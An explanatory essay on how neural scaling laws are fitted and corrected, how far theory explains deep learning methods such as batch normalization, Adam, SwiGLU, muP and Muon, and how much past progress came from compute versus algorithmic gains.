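# Is progress in machine learning mainly empirical, and how far is theory from explaining why scaling works?

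## What scaling laws say and what a theory of them would have to explain

A neural scaling law is a formula, fitted to measurements, that relates a neural network's error to its size and to the amount of data and computation used to train it. Developers of large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots and coding agents, use these formulas to plan training. They train a series of small models, fit a curve to the results and extend the curve to a model that would cost many times more. The method works well enough that companies rely on it for very large training runs. Theory has so far only partly explained why the error falls so regularly.

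### Training, loss and compute

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token. A token is a word or a piece of one. Training starts from random parameters. The developers feed in text, compare the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next, and shift each parameter in the direction that would have given that token a higher probability. They repeat this over billions or trillions of tokens.

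The loss is the average error of the model's predictions on text it has not seen, so lower is better. It is calculated by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averaging over many tokens. A model that typically gives the right token a probability of one in seven has a loss of about 1.95. No model can reach zero, because the same opening can continue in many ways. The loss that remains because of this unpredictability is called the irreducible loss. The rest is the reducible loss, which scaling removes.

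Compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. For each token, making a prediction takes roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Compute is therefore roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens.

Before training begins, developers choose hyperparameters such as the learning rate (the size of each adjustment), the width of the network and its number of layers. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026), a review written for physicists, describes the learning rate as often the most consequential of the settings that govern optimization. Fitting a scaling law assumes that all the hyperparameters are tuned well at every model size. A curve through well-tuned large models and badly tuned small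 ones will have the wrong slope.

### Power laws and straight lines

Most scaling laws are power laws. In a power law y = A/x^a, every doubling of x multiplies y by the same factor. If the exponent a is 0.34, doubling x reduces y to 79% of its previous value, whether x goes from one million to two million or from one billion to two billion. Taking logarithms gives log y = log A − a log x, so a power law plotted on logarithmic axes is a straight line with slope −a.

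For language models, the reducible loss follows a power law. When data is plentiful, L − E = A/N^a, where L is the loss, E is the irreducible loss, N is the number of parameters, and A and a are constants. On log-log axes, L − E plots as a straight line against N, while the raw loss L flattens as it approaches E.

### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

Language model developers first relied on formulas from OpenAI. For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained networks ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, nearly all of them Transformers, the design that large language models still use. They found that the loss fell as a power law in parameters, in data and in compute, with exponents of 0.076, 0.095 and 0.050, as long as neither of the other two was in short supply. Doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5 percent, while a fortyfold change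 in the network's ratio of width to depth moved it by only a few percent. Their formulas had no term for irreducible loss, though they noted that the curves would have to flatten eventually.

They also indicated how to divide compute between model size and training data. The best model size grew as compute to the power 0.73, so a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers followed this guidance. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and both trained on about 300 billion tokens.

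Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, used more than 400 training runs to derive a different rule, that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. They tested it by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. The result became a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio is best only for minimizing training loss on a fixed training budget. A developer who expects heavy use has reason to train a smaller model for longer, since smaller models are cheaper to run.

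The two teams disagreed largely because they counted parameters differently. Kaplan's team left out the embedding parameters, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers, which make up a large share of a small network but a negligible share of a big one. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) simulated training runs from the Chinchilla formula, using only the model sizes in Kaplan's 2020 study and leaving out the embeddings. The exponent for the best model size came out between 0.74 and 0.78, close to Kaplan's 0.73. In their own small experiments, changing how parameters were counted moved the exponent from 0.49 to 0.74, while changing the learning-rate schedule, which the Chinchilla team had blamed, moved it only between 0.46 and 0.49.

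### The formula, and a worked example

Hoffmann and colleagues summed up their runs in one equation:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the irreducible loss. A/N^a is the penalty for using a network of finite size, which falls short of the ideal predictor even when perfectly trained. B/D^b is the penalty for training it on a finite amount of text for a finite number of steps. The coefficients A and B determine how large each penalty is, and the parameter exponent a and data exponent b determine how fast each one shrinks. Papers use conflicting letters for these quantities, so the names are more reliable than the symbols. The team's fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

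For Chinchilla, N is 70 billion and D is 1.4 trillion. Raising 70 billion to the power 0.34 gives about 4,870, so the size penalty is 406.4/4,870, or 0.083. Raising 1.4 trillion to the power 0.28 gives about 2,520, so the data penalty is 410.7/2,520, or 0.163. The predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or 1.94. Compute was about 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or 5.9 × 10^23 operations.

The model was built to have the best balance of size and data, but by its developers' own formula it had too little data. Doubling the data would lower the loss by 0.029, while doubling the parameters would require the same extra compute and lower it by only 0.018.

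Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found out why by recovering the data points from a chart in the original paper, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot, and fitting the equation again. The original team had averaged the errors instead of summing them, which made its optimization program stop before it reached the best fit. Rounding also made the published exponents less accurate. Using 0.28 instead of 0.2849 inflates the data penalty by about 13% for a typical data set.

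| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Size coefficient A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| Parameter exponent a | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Data coefficient B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| Data exponent b | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Size penalty for Chinchilla | 0.083 | 0.081 |
| Data penalty for Chinchilla | 0.163 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss for Chinchilla | 1.94 | 1.97 |

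With the corrected values, doubling either the data or the parameters lowers the loss by about 0.017, as expected when a model's size and training data are balanced. The original and corrected fits predict losses for Chinchilla that differ by less than 2%, but the data penalty in the corrected fit is less than half what it was in the original. Anyone testing a theory against the data exponent would have used 0.28 before the replication and 0.37 after it.

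### Why the fit is delicate

Leaving out the irreducible loss, E, causes larger errors than rounding does. If we plot the raw loss on logarithmic axes without subtracting E, using the original Chinchilla values and assuming unlimited data, the slope gives an apparent exponent of 0.11 at 100 million parameters, 0.06 at one billion and 0.03 at ten billion, although the true exponent is 0.34 throughout. Over a narrow range of sizes, the curve can look like a straight line, and a line fitted to it will give an exponent that is far too small.

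This happens with real models. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, refitted the losses of six models from the open Pythia series and found that dropping the irreducible term changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two and made the fit almost ten times worse. They warn that in practice, omitting the term can easily understate the exponent by more than a factor of two. In the history above, Pearce and Song compare an early exponent for loss against compute of 0.057, fitted without an irreducible term, with 0.155 to 0.178 from the Chinchilla equation. They attribute the gap to the missing term, the uncounted embeddings and the small models.

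Errors in counting parameters can also change the fitted scaling law. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that multiplying every model's parameter count by a constant left the exponents stable and changed only the coefficient A, but adding a constant to every count raised the parameter exponent. The fitting method also needs care. Perhaps the most widely used method fits a parabola to the losses of models that share a compute budget. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) reports that nobody had studied in detail how that approximation behaves when the parameter and data exponents are unequal.

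The Chinchilla equation may be slightly wrong, because it adds the penalties for limited model size and limited data as if they were independent. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) measured how the benefit of more data changes with model size and found that increasing both together helps more than the equation's sum allows. The equation was accurate in the middle of the grid of model and data sizes tested, but off by several percent where a model had far too much or far too little text for its size. Raising the sum of the two penalties to an additional fitted exponent cut extrapolation error by a factor of 1.5 to 3.

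Even with the right equation, the data may not single out one curve. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) gives an example with artificial data in which two curves, each within 1% of the best possible fit, disagreed by a factor of 74.6 about the compute needed to reach a given loss, at 300 times the training range. On four real data sets, curves that fitted at least as well as the standard method's answer disagreed by factors of 14 to 146, though part of that spread came from imperfect searching rather than from the data. These disagreements would look smaller if expressed in loss, because the curve is so flat that small differences in loss correspond to large differences in compute. On the corrected values, lowering Chinchilla's loss by 0.02, about 1%, takes roughly twice the compute. The ambiguity is therefore tolerable for a developer who wants to predict the next model's loss,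 but it is a bigger problem for a theorist who wants a precise exponent to explain.

### Four things that "explaining scaling" can mean

The most modest goal is to fit the curve, and researchers have done that, with the weaknesses just described. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) compare scaling laws to the laws of Kepler and Boyle, which people found by measurement and only later derived from deeper principles.

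A theory would also have to explain why the loss follows a power law rather than falling exponentially towards its floor. When Barkeshli and colleagues fitted both curves to loss as a function of the amount of data, the power law's squared error was 50 to 100 times smaller. Competing explanations attribute the power law to the structure of the data or to the network and its training. Lavie and colleagues caution that the apparent power law may be an artifact of fits with too little freedom.

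A stricter test is to predict the exponents from the properties of the data and the network before training anything. For the equation that Hoffmann's team fitted, results on two-layer networks suggested a parameter exponent of 1/2, and the general theory of step-by-step optimization suggested a data exponent of at most 1/2. The fits gave 0.34 and 0.28. Theory supplied the form of the equation and an upper limit on the data exponent, but the values had to come from experiment. According to Simon and colleagues, no framework can yet predict the exponents robustly across realistic settings.

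Last, a theory could explain why lower loss brings new abilities. Loss is an average over all tokens, and the equation has no terms for abilities such as arithmetic, translation or programming. The Chinchilla team could forecast that their model would have a lower loss than Gopher, but they had to test it to learn that it would score 67.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

### The claims to test

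People often say that practice in machine learning runs ahead of theory. Simon and colleagues agree, writing that the field still uses methods "discovered largely through trial and error". Their agreement is some evidence for this view because they are arguing that a theory is on its way. But such a general claim may have exceptions, so checking it requires looking at how particular methods were developed.

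Another claim is that nobody has estimated how much harder it would be to build a self-improving general AI than to build today's models. Such a system could do all of AI research, and so produce better successors without human researchers. A scaling law alone cannot provide the estimate, because it predicts loss from compute and someone would still have to predict research ability from loss.

A single theoretical advance could greatly reduce the compute needed to lower the loss, if it showed how to raise the scaling exponents. The parameter exponent a and the data exponent b together give an exponent for compute, ab/(a + b), which is 0.178 on the corrected values. At that rate, halving the reducible loss takes about 49 times the compute. If someone found out what sets the compute exponent and managed to double it, halving the reducible loss would take 7 times the compute. Barkeshli and colleagues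 argue that a theory would be useful in practice because knowing what sets the exponents might show how far anyone can raise them.

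## Case histories: where deep learning's main methods came from

A public argument over how much machine learning depends on trial and error began in December 2017 at NIPS, the field's leading conference. Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht had won an award for a paper from ten years earlier, and Rahimi compared current practice to alchemy in the acceptance speech. In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), they explained that the word described a way of working that gets practical results and was not meant as an insult. They were troubled by the quality of the experiments, because researchers were "trying things until they work" and reporting a benchmark score, where an experimental physicist would have run controlled experiments to find the cause.

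The neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, called the comparison insulting and wrong. He argued that inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them, as with the steam engine, because theorists prefer simple phenomena and study complicated ones only once they matter in practice. He also thought the criticism was dangerous, because researchers had once abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, even though the networks worked, when nobody could guarantee that training would converge. They had moved to methods with proofs, which LeCun compared to looking for lost keys under a street light. The Windows on Theory blog post *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* agreed for anyone with a practical goal, but argued that someone who wants to understand the subject does well to start with what theory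 can already handle.

In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi agreed that alchemical approaches are important and wrote that mathematics for its own sake would not help. Rahimi asked for simple experiments and simple theorems, so that newcomers could learn what the best model builders know by intuition. Both sides therefore agreed that practice was ahead of theory, but disagreed about how much that mattered. The alchemy label was still in use in 2024, when Kolter gave a conference keynote titled *Is this really science?* and subtitled "A lukewarm defense of alchemy".

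### Methods that worked before anyone could explain them

One of the talk's examples was batch normalization, which Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy of Google introduced in 2015. During training, a network processes examples in batches. For each unit in a layer, batch normalization subtracts the mean of the unit's values over the batch, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a trainable scale and shift. Networks with batch normalization train much faster. Ioffe and Szegedy attributed this to a reduction in what they called internal covariate shift, in which every update to the early layers changes the inputs to the later layers, so that the later layers have to keep readjusting.

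Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) tested this explanation in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* They trained image classifiers with batch normalization and added random noise after each normalized layer, changing the noise's mean and variance at every step. This made the layers' inputs less stable than in a network without normalization. If the original explanation were right, the benefit should have disappeared, but the noisy network trained almost as well as the normal one and much better than the one without normalization. The team also used a broader definition of the shift, based on how much a layer's gradient (the list of slopes that shows how the loss would change with each parameter) changes when the layers before it are updated. By that measure, batch normalization often made the shift worse.

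Their own explanation was that batch normalization makes the loss smoother as a function of the parameters. The gradient at one point then remains a good guide further along, so training can take larger steps. They measured this effect and proved a version of it under certain conditions. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization*, from the same month in 2018, instead attributes the speed to separating the length of each weight vector from its direction, so that training can adjust the two independently. By then most deep learning models already used batch normalization.

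Adam, the most widely used training algorithm, was published with an incorrect proof. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average of recent gradients and another of their squares. It then moves the parameter by the first average divided by the square root of the second, so a parameter with consistently small gradients still moves at a useful speed. AdamW, the usual version for language models, also shrinks every weight slightly at each step (weight decay). Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba claimed in their paper on Adam that its average regret falls to zero. Regret is the algorithm's total loss during training minus the total loss of the best fixed choice in hindsight. Reddi, Kale and Kumar, in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (2019), traced the error to an assumption that holds only if Adam's effective step size never grows, but it can grow.

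A short example shows how Adam can fail. Suppose the loss in each round is a straight line over the interval from −1 to 1, and the slopes repeat in the order 2.1, −1, −1. The slopes in each cycle add up to 0.1, so the best fixed choice is −1. In the extreme setting where Adam's averages include only the current gradient, Adam divides each gradient by its own size, which makes every step equally long. It therefore takes one step left and two steps right in each cycle, and ends up at +1, the worst point in the interval. Heilman and Mohanty (2026), in *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited*, proved that for every setting of Adam's two averages, some slope slightly above 2, in place of 2.1, has the same effect. They extended the result to AdamW and to Muon, a newer rival described below.

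None of this slowed Adam's adoption. Heilman and Mohanty note that the developers of BERT, GPT-3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3 all used Adam or AdamW with settings to which the earlier counterexample already applied. Reddi and colleagues had proposed a corrected algorithm, AMSGrad, but its proof also contained an error, which Phuong and Phong (2019) found and repaired in *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version*. AMSGrad has the better guarantee, but Adam still seems to be more widely used. The likely reason is that the losses in the counterexamples are chosen after Adam's settings are fixed. Other results cited by Heilman and Mohanty show that when the problem is fixed first, suitable settings exist under which Adam converges. Another possible reason, which Rahimi and Recht suggested in their addendum, is that practitioners adjust their models until gradient descent or Adam can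 fit them, so the models in use are ones that suit the algorithm.

*GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) gives no explanation for why its gated layers work. Each layer of a Transformer contains a small network that multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function (the activation) and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Shazeer added a third matrix. The gated network multiplies the input by two matrices separately, applies the activation to one of the results, and multiplies the two results together number by number. To keep parameters and compute equal, Shazeer made these layers a third narrower.

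| Layer | Loss after full training |
|---|---|
| Standard (ReLU activation) | 1.677 |
| GELU activation, no gate | 1.679 |
| Swish activation, no gate | 1.683 |
| Gate with no activation | 1.648 |
| Gate with Swish (SwiGLU) | 1.636 |
| Gate with GELU (GEGLU) | 1.633 |

Changing only the activation did not help, while gating without an activation gave about two thirds of the best improvement, so most of the benefit comes from the multiplication. Shazeer wrote of the gated layers, "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence". *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) reproduced the improvement in a common code base, where GEGLU lowered the loss from 1.865 to 1.807.

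SwiGLU is now the default in open language models. Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*, still describe the reasons for its advantage as unclear, and propose an explanation. A network learns some patterns in its data faster than others, and the ratio between the fastest and slowest rates, called the condition number, limits how soon training finishes. For n training examples with d input dimensions, they show that gating, which SwiGLU uses, reduces this ratio from order n/d to order n/d². The proof assumes two layers, random inputs and a network so wide that its internal features barely change during training, conditions very different from those of a language model. Their experiments on larger networks, including GPT-2, are consistent with the proof in one respect, since gating sped up the fitting of the training data and left the gap between training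 and test performance about the same.

### Networks that memorize random labels

In the same year as the alchemy talk, Chiyuan Zhang, Recht and three colleagues published the kind of simple experiment that the talk asked for, in *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization*. They took CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 training images in ten classes, and replaced every label with a random one, so an image of a frog might now be labelled "truck". Standard networks still learned all the training labels, with essentially the same settings as before. On new images they did no better than chance, because the random labels had no pattern to learn.

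The result undermined the classical account of generalization, the ability to do well on examples outside the training set. Classical theory bounds a model's test error by its training error plus a term for its capacity, meaning the range of functions it can represent. One common measure of capacity, Rademacher complexity, is based on how well the model could fit random labels on the same inputs. These networks could fit random labels perfectly, so the capacity term took its largest possible value and the bound guaranteed nothing. Yet the same networks, trained on the true labels, classified most new images correctly. Their capacity was the same in both cases, so it could not explain why they generalized only when trained on the true labels. The networks still generalized fairly well when the team turned off the usual safeguards against memorization, such as weight decay.

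Developers had for years been training networks with more parameters than examples, though no theory justified it. The experiment showed that the available theory could not explain their success, and later researchers had to look for an explanation in the data and in the solutions that training tends to find.

### The edge of stability

Optimization theory had a clear rule for how large the learning rate can be, and that rule turned out to describe training well, though in an unexpected way.

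For a bowl-shaped loss f(x) = ½ax², where a is the curvature, the slope at x is ax. With learning rate η, one step of gradient descent moves x to x − ηax, so every step multiplies x by 1 − ηa. If this factor is between −1 and 1, x gets closer to the minimum at 0. If ηa is greater than 2, the factor is below −1, and each step jumps across the minimum and lands further away on the other side. Gradient descent is therefore stable only for curvatures up to 2/η. With a curvature of 20, a learning rate of 0.09 gives a factor of −0.8, and after ten steps the distance from the minimum is about a tenth of what it was. A learning rate of 0.11 gives a factor of −1.2, and after ten steps the distance is about six times as large.

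A neural network's loss has a different curvature in each direction, and its sharpness is the largest of these. Traditional theory assumed that successful training keeps the sharpness below 2/η, where η is the learning rate. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021), Cohen, Kaur and colleagues measured the sharpness during full-batch gradient descent, which computes each step from all the training data rather than a small random batch. In one run, the learning rate was 0.01, so the limit was 200. The sharpness rose steadily to 200, and the parameters began to swing back and forth by growing amounts along the most sharply curved direction, as the bowl calculation predicts. After about 215 steps the loss jumped. According to the calculation, training should then have diverged, but the loss came back down and kept falling unevenly, while the sharpness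 stayed at or just above 200.

The pattern held across architectures, tasks and learning rates. When the team cut the learning rate partway through a run, which raised the limit from 200 to 300, the sharpness immediately started to climb again until it reached the new limit. A very small learning rate could avoid the edge, but it made training much slower, taking 3,700 steps instead of 1,000 in one comparison. Earlier researchers had seen parts of this behavior, but no theory had predicted it, and the team wrote in the 2021 paper that they did not know why sharpness rises.

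The explanation for the plateau came a year later. Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, pointed out that the bowl calculation treats curvature as fixed, whereas in a real network it changes from place to place. They added the next term of the approximation, the cubic one, and found that large swings along the steepest direction push the parameters towards flatter regions. Let x be the size of the swing and y the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η. Their simplified equations are

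x(next) = −(1 + ηy)x

y(next) = y + η(α − βx²/2)

where α is the rate at which ordinary training raises the sharpness and β is the strength of the correction. While the swings are small, y rises. Once y is positive, the swings grow at every step. When x² passes 2α/β, y starts to fall, and after it drops below zero the swings die down and the cycle begins again. With a change of variables these become the equations that ecologists use for populations of predators and prey.

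Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, then averaged out the swings and derived a smooth path for the parameters. The predicted loss curves closely matched those of several practical architectures, both for gradient descent and for RMSProp, which is Adam without the average of past gradients. This is a demanding numerical test for a theory of training, but the derivation is informal, covers only full-batch training, and takes the initial rise in sharpness as given. Simon and colleagues report that theorists have proved the rise for deep linear networks, which have no activation functions, but that a quantitative explanation for realistic networks is still missing. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) proposes that for sharpness to rise, the level at which training would settle has to be higher than the starting level,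 and the learning rate has to leave room for the increase.

Until 2026 it was unclear whether any of this applied to language models, because measuring sharpness in a large network takes a lot of compute and because developers train language models on small batches with AdamW. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, generalized the definition to cover such training and tested models of up to 787 million parameters. At most points in training, the learning rate was close to the critical value. Training was no longer at the edge of stability when the learning rate became very small, as it does at the end of a run, or when the batches fell below a certain size. They also found that the loss always curved downwards in some directions, where the quadratic approximation fails at any learning rate.

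### Tuning a small model to set up a large one

In other cases the mathematics came first. The clearest example is maximal update parameterization (muP), a set of rules for changing a network's settings as it gets wider. It addresses the problem of choosing a learning rate for a large network. The best rate for a small network is usually wrong for a large one, and nobody can afford to train a very large model dozens of times to find the right value.

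The rules come from how sums grow with width. In a hidden layer of width n, each unit adds up n terms, one per incoming weight. At the start of training the weights are random, so the terms partly cancel and their sum grows only as √n. The usual practice of making the initial weights proportional to 1/√n offsets this growth. A gradient step, however, changes all n weights in line with the unit's current inputs, so the changes reinforce one another and their sum grows as n. Under Adam, each weight moves by roughly the learning rate η whatever the size of its gradient, so one step changes the unit's output by about ηn. If a developer widens a network from 256 to 4,096 units without changing η, every step has 16 times the effect. To keep the effect constant, the hidden layers' learning rate must scale as 1/n.

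The other layers need their own rules. In the first layer, the number of weights feeding each unit does not depend on the network's width, so the learning rate can stay the same as the network widens. The final layer's output must be smaller than usual at the start of training. Simon and colleagues trace this rule to 2018 studies of very wide shallow networks, which were part of a debate about infinitely wide networks. Under the usual scaling, infinitely wide networks stop learning new internal features. Reducing the output forces the weights to move further, which restores feature learning. In 2021, Greg Yang and Edward Hu extended the idea to networks of any depth and combined the rules into muP.

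Yang, Hu and colleagues showed the practical benefit a year later in *Tensor Programs V*. If each step has the same effect at every width, the best learning rate should also be about the same, so a developer can tune a small model and copy the settings to a larger one. The team tuned a model with 40 million parameters and copied its settings to one with 6.7 billion, which beat the published scores of the GPT-3 model of that size. The tuning took 7% as much compute as the final training run. They also tuned a 13-million-parameter model and used its settings to beat the published results for BERT-large, which has 350 million parameters. That tuning took as much compute as training BERT-large once.

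The mathematics shows that the effect of each step stays stable as width grows towards infinity, but the team still had to check by experiment that the best settings hardly change at the widths people actually use. The argument also doesn't directly cover depth or the length of training. For depth, Simon and colleagues describe two candidate rules, dividing each layer's contribution by the depth or by its square root. These lead to different kinds of network, and they consider it unclear which is more important.

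### Diffusion models

Diffusion models, which generate most AI images and much AI video, also started from a derivation, which Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues published in 2015 in *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics*. The method repeatedly mixes a little random noise into an image until only noise remains. Each version is √(1 − β) times the previous one plus √β times fresh noise, where β is small. Mathematics known for decades implies that, for such small steps, the reverse step has the same simple bell-curve form, so a network only has to learn where the centre of that curve lies. Applying the learned reverse steps to pure noise produces a new image.

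Theory supplied the whole design of diffusion models, but the early images were unimpressive and the method attracted limited attention for several years. In 2020 Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel made it competitive with the best image generators. They trained the network to predict the noise in each image, and they dropped the weights that the theory assigned to different noise levels because experiments showed that the simpler objective produced better images.

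### From Shampoo to Muon

Adam treats every parameter separately, although the weights of a layer form a matrix. Vineet Gupta, Tomer Koren and Yoram Singer used that structure in Shampoo, an optimizer (a training algorithm) from 2018. If G is the gradient of a weight matrix, Shampoo keeps running sums L of GGᵀ and R of GᵀG, and subtracts a multiple of L^(−1/4) G R^(−1/4) from the weights. The formula came from the theory of regret, with a proof for convex (bowl-shaped) problems, which are much simpler than neural networks.

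In 2024 Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse pointed out that if Shampoo keeps no history of past gradients, its update keeps the directions in the current gradient matrix and makes all their strengths equal. In symbols, it replaces G = UΣVᵀ, where U and V contain the directions and Σ contains the strengths, with UVᵀ. Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues released the same year, applies this operation to a running average of gradients and computes it approximately with a few matrix multiplications. Jordan's team developed Muon on Modded-NanoGPT, a public contest to bring a small language model to a target loss as fast as possible. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, later trained its trillion-parameter Kimi K2 model with a version of Muon.

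The size of Muon's advantage over AdamW depends heavily on how well researchers tune AdamW. In the public logs for one track of the speed contest, AdamW reached the target in 5,625 steps and Muon in 3,325, which is 41% fewer. But the AdamW figure comes from a single run, and *The Newton-Muon Optimizer* (2026) warns that participants have tuned the settings behind later records heavily around Muon. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a 2025 comparison that found a speedup of roughly 30%, which shrank to about 10% as models and data grew.

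More recent tests confirm the gain on small models. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) reports that, with learning rates tuned separately for each model size and amount of data, Muon's loss was 0.03 to 0.20 lower than AdamW's at 60 million parameters. For comparison, the corrected Chinchilla formula implies that doubling the data for a model of that size from 20 to 40 tokens per parameter lowers the loss by about 0.2.

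*When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compared Muon with AdamW on two small language models and two image classifiers. Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 paired runs with equal data. With equal training time, AdamW won on language, because the standard implementation of Muon spent more than half the time on its own matrix calculations. Muon's results also depended more on the choice of settings. With one randomly chosen setting for each optimizer, Muon fell 13.7% short of the best available result on average, compared with 7.5% for AdamW. These were small models on a single chip, and a faster implementation of Muon could change the result for training time.

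Theory may also explain why the advantage shrinks. Modern networks rescale their internal values, so doubling a whole weight matrix has little or no effect on the output, and only the matrix's direction matters. Earlier analyses had shown that weight decay then indirectly controls how fast that direction turns. Hyperball, a method from Wen and colleagues, controls this directly by fixing the length of each matrix and of each update. At 1.2 billion parameters, AdamW needed 20 to 30% more data to match Muon with Hyperball, compared with about 10% more to match ordinary Muon. The best learning rate also changed less as networks became deeper or wider, by a factor of about 1.4 instead of 2 to 4. In the speed contest, though, Hyperball did not reduce the number of steps Muon needed. In a test at 8 billion parameters, Hyperball's loss was 0.04 lower than AdamW's, but the team chose the settings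 for both by hand.

Even the largest of these gains is modest in terms of the scaling law. An optimizer that always saves 30% of the data reduces the coefficient of the data term but doesn't change the exponent.

### How much weight the cases can bear

A list like this one depends on who compiles it. Rahimi and Recht had reason to pick batch normalization, and a theorist has reason to pick muP. Failures are mostly absent, which makes both approaches look better than they are. The 2021 retest of Transformer modifications, a rare partial count, found that most brought no meaningful improvement. The Evolved Transformer, found by automated search, scored 1.890 against 1.865 for the unmodified design. Theory has its own failures, such as AMSGrad, which has a better guarantee than Adam but fewer users. Without knowing how many ideas of each kind researchers tried, nobody can use the successes to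 estimate which approach is more productive.

The division into two kinds is also rough. Adam is listed above as practice-led, but its division by past gradients comes from AdaGrad, an algorithm that John Duchi, Elad Hazan and Yoram Singer derived from regret bounds in 2011. Shampoo also builds on AdaGrad. Batch normalization started from a hypothesis about training that turned out to be wrong. Muon took its central operation from theory but was refined largely through a contest. If "theory-led" were defined more strictly, to require that the mathematics came first, that it fixed the details and that the method then worked as predicted, muP would qualify, and perhaps nothing else on this list would.

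A fair tally would also weight each method by how much it improved models. The Transformer came out of experiments with translation systems, and its measured gain is among the largest, so a dozen smaller theoretical successes might not outweigh it.

The cases rule out the strongest version of the claim, that theory has contributed nothing to practice. They also indicate what sort of theory has been useful. Yang and Hu saved most of the compute needed to tune a large model by working out how a sum of n terms grows with n, without needing to know what a network learns or why its loss follows a power law.

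## How much of past progress came from compute, data and new methods

Researchers compare methods by how much compute each one saves. Suppose a model trained with an old method reaches a certain loss after 10^21 operations, and one trained with a new method reaches the same loss after 2.5 × 10^20. The new method then has a compute-equivalent gain of 4. A developer can use it to train an equally good model with a quarter of the compute, or a better model with the same amount of compute.

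The gain from a new method may depend on how much compute the developer has. A method that lowers only the coefficient of the scaling law saves the same fraction of compute at every budget, while a method that raises the exponent saves a larger fraction as the budget grows. Methods whose gain changes with compute are called scale-dependent innovations, and much of the disagreement about past progress is about how much of that progress came from them.

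Researchers have estimated gains by statistically analyzing models that others have published, and by training their own models with and without a particular innovation.

### Statistical fits to published models

The simplest fit tracks, year by year, the least compute anyone has needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Hernandez and Brown did this for image classifiers in 2020 and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark network from 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019. Few language benchmarks stay useful for that long, so researchers studying language models usually take all the models they can find and fit an equation that relates performance to compute and date.

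Using data from hundreds of language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Over about the same period, the compute used for training grew roughly ten-million-fold. The two factors multiply, so it makes sense to compare them on a logarithmic scale, where 22,000 is 4.3 powers of ten and ten million is 7. On these figures, compute contributed a little over 60% of the progress, and the rest came from other improvements, such as new architectures and better data.

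The equation behind the 22,000 assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. In practice some have better methods, and if they also have more compute, the fit cannot separate the effects of the two. Parker Whitfill made this objection in 2025. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, report that correcting for it may lower the estimate by about a factor of ten. Anson Ho, the lead author of the 2024 study, called the objection potentially devastating in a newsletter essay for the research group Epoch AI, and described the correction as a growth rate up to nine times slower. The two descriptions differ greatly, since a total ten times smaller is still 2,200, while exponential growth at a ninth of the rate would have multiplied efficiency by only about three. Under either, compute's share of the progress rises to two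 thirds or more.

Other fits are even more fragile. The estimates Ho collected for the essay run from 1.1 to 300 times a year, and a few individual trend lines imply 30,000 times a year because they pass through only a handful of models. A commenter on the post *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* said its result depends mainly on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Many people believe the developers of both models used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. If so, any later model that matches them with little compute looks like a large gain in efficiency.

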